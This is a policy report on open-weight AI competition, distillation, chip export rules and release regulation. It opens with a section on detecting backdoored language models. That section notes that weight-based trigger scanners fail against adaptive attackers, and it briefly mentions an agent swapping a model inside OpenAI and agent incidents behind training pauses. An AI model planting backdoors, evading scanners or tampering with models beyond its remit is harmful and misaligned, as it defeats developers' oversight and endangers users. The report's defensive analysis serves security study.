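Scanners can find some backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

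Microsoft's method relies on traces of the poisoned training appearing in text the model generates freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on another backdoored model, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method of looking for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but in none of the 16 where the attacker had adapted to the method. Scanning is therefore worth doing, especially against careless attackers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

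The files that come with a model can be malicious. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face removed a fake OpenAI repository that installed data-stealing software. Running the repository's code downloaded this software from the internet, so a scan of the stored files could miss it. The download would have failed on a machine without internet access.

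A company can also check a model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, against the one its publisher lists. This would reveal a swap like the one the agent made inside OpenAI, but not a backdoor planted by the original publisher. The company can limit that risk by running outside models without internet access, passwords or permission to change other systems. A tampered model's output could still be unsafe to train on, so the company would also need to record which model wrote each training example and test the finished system for unexpected behaviour.

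## Price competition and its effect on frontier developers' safety choices

A frontier developer can lose customers to a cheaper open-weight model even if it protects its own weights and training data perfectly. This competition may also lead the developer to spend less time testing its models, for fear of losing its lead.

### How published weights lower prices

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens (all figures here are invented). To recover this, it has to earn $2 per million tokens above its running costs. If those costs are $1 per million, it has to charge $3. Then a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model that costs the same to run. Any company with suitable hardware can now sell access for slightly more than $1, because it has no training bill to recover. The first developer can match that price without losing money on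 each sale, but it earns almost nothing towards its next model.

Prices fall mainly for abilities that were at the frontier a few months earlier, because open models are released later than closed ones. Many companies are willing to host these open models. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms, since a cloud company can profit from whichever model is popular.

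The largest open models attract fewer hosts. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. Moonshot's licence also requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. This presumably lets Moonshot take a share of those hosts' income.

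List prices differ widely. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) lists July prices per million output tokens: $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) lists October prices per million input tokens: $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and as little as 15 cents for DeepSeek. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs $2 for input, so an open model isn't always cheaper than a closed one.

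Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI was cutting the prices of its smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, by 80% and 20% respectively, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Liu attributes this to Chinese competition, which is probably part of the explanation, but the two companies were also competing with each other for customers. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites data on about 120,000 companies that use their tools, showing that Anthropic's share of those companies' spending on the two developers fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September.

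### Open models' share of use and spending

The best figures come from gateways, services that pass customers' requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that open-weight models' share of tokens on its gateway rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, but only to 8.6%. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that their share of tokens reached 62% on 22 August, but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

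On OpenRouter, another gateway, Chinese developers received 48% of requests between 5 and 11 October, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. Some Chinese models are closed, so these figures don't measure open models' share. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who separates OpenRouter's traffic into open and closed models, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of tokens.

These figures probably overstate open models' position in the wider market, because developers on a gateway can switch models easily and the figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Dataconomy reports that free promotions in other companies' software have also inflated the count for at least one open model, MiniMax M2.5. The two gateways' customers also differ greatly. Subtracting OpenAI's and Google's shares from the October total leaves Anthropic with about 4% of OpenRouter's requests.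 On Vercel in July, Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending.

Vercel's data also show that revenue can grow during a price war. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models. Total spending rose by 37%, so spending on models outside the open-weight group rose by at least 25%. Customers often keep the expensive model for the parts of a job that need it. The software company Cursor estimated that building a web browser with GPT-5.5 alone would cost just over $10,000, while dividing the work between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would cost $1,339.

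The companies' reported revenues support the same conclusion. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and unnamed sources told Axios it was near $70 billion by late September 2026. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, or roughly threefold in three months. Anthropic's growth was still fast but slowing by October, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

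These revenue figures are strong evidence that open models are not depriving frontier developers of money. The price pressure could still be harmful, because revenue might have grown even faster without it and the companies' costs have also risen enormously. Patience argues that open models can limit what other companies charge without winning much of the market. If that's right, their effect would appear mainly in profit margins, which are harder for outsiders to see than sales.

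### What a delay costs

The usual argument that competition weakens safety concerns time. Let L be a developer's lead over the nearest open-weight model, in months, and D the length of a delay for further testing. If the rival keeps working at the same pace:

lead after the delay = L − D

A two-month delay would cut a four-month lead to two months, and a seven-month lead to five. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation could extend the lead to nine months, which the same delay would cut to seven.

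If customers pay a premium only until an open model catches up, a developer with a four-month lead loses half of its premium period to the two-month delay, while one with a nine-month lead loses only 22%. A longer lead therefore reduces how much a developer loses by being cautious.

The formula exaggerates the cost when the rival depends on the delayed model. A company that learns by distilling Claude can't distil a version that Anthropic hasn't released. If a share s of the rival's progress during the delay would have come from the new model, then:

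lead after the delay = L − (1 − s)D

With L = 4, D = 2 and s = 0.5, the developer keeps three months of its lead instead of two. The value of s is unknown, for the same reasons that we don't know how much distillation contributes to the short lag.

A developer that delays releasing a finished model loses sales, but it can continue its research and even use the model internally. If it stops training, it also risks losing its technical lead.

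For most release decisions, though, the nearest competitor is another closed developer. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. If Anthropic delayed a release by two months, it would probably lose more business to OpenAI than to Moonshot. Open models add to the pressure to release quickly, but most of that pressure would remain without them.

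*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making very advanced AI safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. If this is right, whether the lag is four months or nine matters little for the largest risks. The extra months could still allow ordinary precautions, such as running another round of tests or fixing software flaws.

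### What developers did under pressure

Competition has changed at least one written safety commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a rewrite of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that if it slowed down and others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research.

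Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic had already warned in the earlier policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but he accepts that the company gave people the impression of a firmer promise. Anthropic also made the change because, under the old rules, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger a very costly pause, which gave the company an incentive not to announce it. That is a real flaw, but the cost of a pause depends partly on competition.

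Developers nevertheless paused some training several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents with its agents, and later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

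Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but in the same essay he rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

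These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim, that competition makes pausing impossible, but they are weaker evidence about routine decisions. OpenAI's pauses followed serious security failures, when continuing could have led to more break-ins and government action. It had also moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so shelving the earlier model did not delay its development for long. Anthropic stopped releasing new models while it had the highest-scoring public one, which is when its own policy makes a pause easiest. A pause by a company that was behind its competitors would be much better evidence that safety can outweigh competition.

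Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Competition could also weaken safeguards. Wildeford and Bearman worry that the most permissive model will win customers and that investment in safety will go unrewarded. Some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June, which is some evidence that customers dislike restrictions. But after Fable 5 returned from a three-week suspension caused by export controls, it quickly reached 13.2% of spending on Vercel. Customers apparently tolerate safeguards when the model is good enough, but they have less reason to do so when an open model does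 the job equally well.

To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to know how long developers spent on testing, which safeguards they removed, and whether either changed when an open rival came close to matching their models. Public announcements of pauses can't provide this information because a company is unlikely to announce that it cut testing from six weeks to three.

### Why developers publish weights

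A company can gain a lot from giving its model away. Free weights give a new or little-known developer a quick way into foreign markets where customers might not trust its servers. Moonshot's licence requires the largest products built on Kimi K3.1 Pro to display the model's name, so the company gets publicity as well as fees from large hosts.

Publishing can also make a developer's technology a standard. If engineers build their software around Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded open-weight family, some will later buy Alibaba's cloud services or its larger closed models. National policy is another likely motive in China, where the government treats AI as central to its competition with the United States. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which could help China depend less on Nvidia. Some organisations, such as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publish models mainly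 so that others can study them.

A company acting on any of these motives could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic without trying to. Better evidence of intent would be internal plans that set a rival's losses as a goal, or government subsidies that depended on undercutting American companies. A price held below running costs for a long time would also be suspicious, though companies sometimes accept losses to attract customers.

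Open weights make it easier to test whether a developer is selling below cost. If independent, unsubsidised hosts can profitably sell the same model at about the developer's price, the developer probably isn't. Moonshot's behaviour looks more like an attempt to make money, since it charges far more than DeepSeek and restricts large hosts from competing with it for free.

#### Who still publishes their strongest model

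By late 2026, the leading Chinese developers had split on this. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as the company's flagship. But Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own hard exploit test, the published model solved 81% of problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. The reduction is modest, but Moonshot chose to publish a less dangerous model while under heavy competition.

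Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November and promised to release smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Meta did something similar in October. It kept its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed, and three days after releasing it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep their flagships closed. It may become normal for developers to give away their second-best model, because they get much of the publicity and still have a better one to sell.

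### Concentrated power and the race

Supporters of open weights argue that competition limits the power of a few companies. A closed developer can raise its prices, withdraw a model or decide who may use it, and a government can order it to cut customers off. When Fable was suspended for three weeks, for example, companies that had built products on it had to find an alternative, whereas nobody could have taken back a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Even people who never use an open model benefit if its existence keeps prices down.

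This protection is partial. Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of spending on Vercel in July, even though open models handled more than a third of the tokens. Running the largest open models also takes expensive hardware, so some of the power passes to cloud companies and to governments that control the supply of chips. Open weights also do little to limit whatever advantage a frontier developer gains from using its best model privately for months.

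Critics reply that each strong open release shortens everyone's lead and encourages the next company to hurry. Wildeford and Bearman think the danger grows as AI systems do more AI research, because a developer that catches up can use its new model to advance faster. This concern is reasonable for open models close to the frontier but much less convincing for those a year behind, which can hold down the price of routine work without threatening anyone's technical lead.

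Restricting the strongest open models would relieve some of the commercial pressure on frontier developers, but it would also remove one of the few checks on their prices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other, and none of them would have to spend the extra revenue on safety.

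## What governments have done about open-weight models and distillation

By December 2026, governments had done much more to control advanced chips than to stop distillation or limit the publication of weights. The United States had a binding rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, but its measures against distillation were mostly memoranda, accusations and bills that had not become law. The European Union had binding rules on releasing models, but these were lenient for most open-weight models.

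| Measure | Acts on | Legal force | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 (US) | Copying | Policy for federal agencies, no duties for companies | Issued in April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (US) | Copying | Would authorise sanctions | Passed a House committee in April, still not law in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (US) | Copying and defence | Would create voluntary standards | Introduced in October, referred to a House committee |
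| AI Act (EU) | Release | Binding, with fines | In force for general-purpose models |
| Export control on closed weights (US) | Transfer of weights | Binding on paper, but not enforced | Rescinded in November |
| Remote-access rule (US) | Chips | Binding | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts (US) | Chips | Would be binding | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |

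### Action against copying

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum called NSTM-4. It describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The Next Web reports that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with AI companies and exploring ways to hold those responsible accountable. The intelligence may help OpenAI or Anthropic, but the memorandum itself doesn't punish anyone. In June, President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

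The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but Congress had still not passed it by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters may have to reintroduce it.

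In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House official who signed NSTM-4, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that he also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture.

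The dates make it unlikely that Kimi K3 got most of its ability from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and then suspended it for three weeks, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it would have had only a few weeks to collect them. Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models for much longer.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies that distilled covertly on an industrial scale could face financial sanctions or be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send US technology to a company on this list, and the department usually refuses. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*.

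A listing would not necessarily stop Moonshot from building or publishing strong models. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under the name Zhipu, in January 2025, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions might hurt Moonshot more, because they can bar Americans from doing business with a company altogether. Large American hosts could not then sign the agreement that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires.

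### Rules on publishing weights

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from these last two duties.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

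A common estimate of the calculations in training is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. A model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is below the threshold. With 60 billion, it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Distillation makes the threshold a less reliable test of danger, because a student model may reach the same ability with less training of its own.

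The Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit which models count as open source. A licence that restricts use above a certain scale doesn't qualify, so Kimi K3.1 Pro probably isn't exempt anyway. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who does this would usually have no duties under these rules.

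The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but for an open-weight model this would only stop new downloads from the provider.

The United States has no general federal ban on publishing weights. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of certain closed models' weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The removal did not affect developers who publish their weights, because the control had never applied to them.

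Congress is also considering broader safety rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. The revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict. These measures could give the government more information about an open model's developer but would not by themselves stop a release.

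The UK has no statute specifically on publishing model weights. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They give the government considerable control over the output of chatbots there, but much less over how foreigners use downloaded Chinese weights.

### Controls on chips and computing power

US export rules already limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already in a data centre if the operator starts using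 them for such customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, either at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, for a total of about 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

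At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer that stayed below the US limit would find it very hard to train a new frontier model. It could still fine-tune or run an existing one, so the rule is much better suited to slowing the development of new models than to preventing misuse of existing ones.

The rule also requires more identity checks. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before sending the chips. These checks apply to people who rent computing power, not those who query Claude or GPT, so they do little to stop the fake accounts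 that distillers use.

The government's legal authority for the rule is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to assert wider powers than BIS had claimed before. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

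#### Early signs of an effect

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. An unnamed person told Reuters that this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The same person said the chip rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

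This is the best evidence so far that the measures are slowing Chinese developers, but it comes from anonymous sources, and AI companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so most of its expected effect had not yet happened. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, that month. The company said a new design let the model match others about three or four times larger, which, if true, would offset some of the loss of chips.

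#### The chip bills

Congress may soon tighten the controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as a permanent ban, so the length may have changed during negotiations. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

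The administration has loosened some controls on China's access to AI chips and tightened others. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November, the department put the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports doubts about how much the listing adds to existing controls.

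In the Townhall opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that such controls encourage China to build its own supply chain. He compares them to the 1998 satellite controls he voted for, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A Chinese supply chain is a real long-term danger, but shipment figures don't measure how well the chips perform. Controls that delay Chinese developers for two years could be useful even if they eventually help Huawei, provided American companies and governments use the time to improve security.

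### Testing and official warnings

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI test open-weight models and publish the results, but neither can forbid a release. Their tests of Chinese models also tend to come late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, when people could already download the weights. The results can still help a hospital or a bank judge how quickly it needs to fix its systems.

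Three US security agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, have warned companies about distillation and recommended defences, but companies don't have to adopt them. The AI Cyber Defense Act would add voluntary NIST standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would work with industry to define these attacks. Each developer now decides for itself what counts as distillation, so a common definition would make companies' figures easier to compare.

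### Release rules based on tests

A government could base its rules on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power was used to train it. The developer would fine-tune the model as an attacker might, test it, and compare the results with limits set in advance. It could publish the weights of a model below the lowest limit, offer a more capable one only through an API, and restrict the most dangerous ones to vetted users. These rules would cover a distilled model that took little computing power to train.

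Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are released. Attackers may also get more out of a model as the software around it improves, so a model that passes a test at release might fail it six months later.

Regulators could allow for this by setting the limits well below the level they consider dangerous. They could also require a period of API access before the weights are published, while the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Neither step would catch every mistake, but both are much safer than publishing the weights on the first day. Another possibility is to publish a less dangerous version of the model. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

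A more basic problem is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If the US government restricted only American developers, companies that wanted a strong open model would have another reason to choose a Chinese one. The government could extend the rules to American cloud companies and hosting sites that offer Chinese models. That would make a dangerous model less convenient for casual users, but a capable criminal group could still download it from a foreign site.

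Test-based rules are therefore worth having mainly for a small number of models with severe risks, and only if the testing is good.

### Delaying publication

A mandatory delay would let a developer sell access to a model immediately but make it wait before publishing the weights, which would give defenders time to fix flaws. Moonshot already waited twelve days between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and publishing the weights, but that is too short to fix most flaws.

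Suppose one developer would match a restricted closed model's hacking ability after L₁ months and another, in a different country, after L₂. If only the first country imposes a delay of d months, attackers get the ability after:

wait = min(L₁ + d, L₂)

With L₁ = 4, L₂ = 5 and d = 6, the six-month delay makes attackers wait five months instead of four, so defenders gain one month. If both countries impose the delay, attackers wait ten months and defenders gain six.

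This is a strong argument against a long delay in one country alone, but it also shows how much an agreement between countries could achieve. The agreement would need to cover only the few developers near the frontier, who could still earn money from API access during the delay. However, any country could gain users by leaving the agreement early.

Defenders also have to use the time that a delay gives them. By November, maintainers had marked as fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's project found in open-source software, so waiting alone would not have solved the problem. A delay also keeps new open-weight models from defenders who may need them. In July, Hugging Face needed to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines when closed models refused to help with its investigation.

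### Making developers liable

If developers had to pay for harm their models caused, they would have a reason to test the models carefully before publishing them. That reason would be much weaker if courts could rarely trace an attack to a particular model.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $50 million from publishing a model, and there is a 1% chance that someone will use it to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so publishing does more harm than good. If courts can trace only one in ten such attacks to the model, the developer expects to pay $10 million in compensation and still expects to profit. If the developer also has only $2 billion to pay with, its expected payment falls to $2 million.

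Liability could also discourage useful releases. A university cannot control how others use a small model it publishes, and the risk of a lawsuit could stop it from releasing one. A fairer rule would hold developers responsible for skipping reasonable tests, not for every later crime. It could also cover people who knowingly publish versions without safeguards. Courts are good at deciding whether a company ignored a standard test, which is much easier to prove than which model a hacker used.

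The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects hobbyists but may not protect a company that uses open weights to sell other services. Victims would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which would be difficult if a criminal had deliberately changed the model.

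### Penalties for distillers

Hansen argues that penalties would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. A listing or sanction could make it harder for a distiller to buy chips, raise money or find foreign customers, and the threat might deter other companies from starting to distill.

It is hard to define the offence without punishing ordinary research. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports objections that the Model Theft Act relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so an AI developer could partly decide what the government punishes. Critics also say the government would need too little evidence to put a company on the public list and could rely on accusations from competitors.

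CNAS's definition is also broad, covering large-scale extraction by anyone who gets round technical, contractual or geographic controls to develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. It might cover the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers, depending on how they got access and what counts as large-scale. It would not cover an American company that used fake accounts to distil Claude for its own product, which gives some support to China's complaint about double standards.

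The critics 何 describes propose a narrower test that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence in each case and explicit protection for open-source and safety research. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from another Washington think tank, similarly focuses on authorisation and deception rather than the technique itself.

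The narrower test is better. It would cover a company that ran thousands of accounts under false names, but not a student who saved a few hundred answers from her own account. It would miss some real distillation, such as purchases through a reseller that the buyer could plausibly claim was legitimate, but that is acceptable because the law's penalties could destroy a company.

Penalties also come after the copying has happened. In *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor objected that nobody can stop software at the border and that better defences are the answer. The objection is right about weights that are already public, but less convincing about the next model, because a developer that loses chips or investors may take longer to train it.

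### Letting American developers distil too

In September 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued instead that American open-weight developers should be allowed to distil frontier models too. The present rules put American developers who follow them at a disadvantage if Chinese rivals ignore them. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin training its own model. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, has been accused of distilling Claude without permission, so Thinking Machines may have learned from Claude indirectly despite the rules.

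Congress could let American developers distil frontier models by making terms that forbid it unenforceable against them, or frontier developers could sell licences. The first option would seriously hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, because they would pay for expensive training and their competitors would benefit from it. They might respond by raising prices, showing less of their models' reasoning or keeping their best models private.

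Publishing distilled models also creates a security problem. If an American developer distils a frontier model and publishes the weights, Chinese companies can download the result and distil it again without needing fake accounts. Permitting Americans to do this would in effect permit everyone to distil frontier models, though with a delay.

Supporters could answer that the copied abilities would spread anyway and that it is better for people to build on American models than on Chinese ones. That is a reasonable argument for office work and ordinary programming, where wider access does little harm, but a weak one for hacking and biology, where the extra months before an ability becomes public may protect people. A paid licence that excluded dangerous subjects and confidential material from older models, such as exact reasoning traces, would keep much of the benefit, although developers would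 have little reason to sell one cheaply to a competitor.

### Legal room to share warnings

A distiller can spread its requests across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon so that each company sees only part of the campaign. CNAS identifies four kinds of evidence that could reveal it: what the customer asks for, who the customer is, where the traffic comes from and how it changes over time. If the companies combined this evidence, they could find connections that none of them would notice alone.

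AI companies have legal and commercial reasons to be cautious. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and privacy promises restrict what companies can reveal about customers. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises not to share users' inputs and model outputs with the model's developer. When someone distils Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may therefore see little or none of the activity.

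Congress could explicitly permit AI companies to share technical signs of distillation. In 2015 it passed a similar law, which protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats. It is much less clear whether that protection would cover sharing information about paying customers who break a company's terms.

A few large companies could, however, use the arrangement to shut out a smaller competitor. If OpenAI wrongly marked a start-up as a distiller and Anthropic and Google followed, the start-up could lose access to every leading model in a day. The law should therefore allow companies to share evidence, but not prices or business plans, and require each company to make its own decision about a ban. It should also give customers a way to appeal. With those limits, this is one of the more promising proposals, because it costs little and doesn't depend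 on cooperation from China.

### Public money for defence

Governments can also fund defences that make attacks less successful. These defences work against attacks using open or closed models from any country, and they remain useful after a model's weights are public.

Governments could pay to deal with reported software flaws fairly cheaply. If each of the 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws in Anthropic's November ledger took two days of work at $1,000 a day, the total would be about $9.7 million. Many reports would turn out to be wrong or trivial and some flaws would take much longer, but even ten times that amount would be a small expense for a government.

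Even with funding, people need time to learn how an old piece of software works, and volunteers may not want a stranger to rewrite their code. A fix also protects nobody until organisations install it. Paying maintainers long-term salaries and helping hospitals and local governments install fixes would probably achieve more than another programme to find flaws.

If taxpayers fund the repairs, AI developers can release more dangerous models while others bear the cost. A levy on the largest developers would be fairer, but it would be hard to collect from a foreign company that gives its weights away. The flaws exist whoever pays, so it makes sense to start the repairs with public money and debate the levy later.

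Spending on defences is less reassuring for biological threats than for hacking, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture. The case for withholding a model is therefore stronger when its main danger is biological, and governments could reasonably set a lower limit on how capable such a model can be and still be published.
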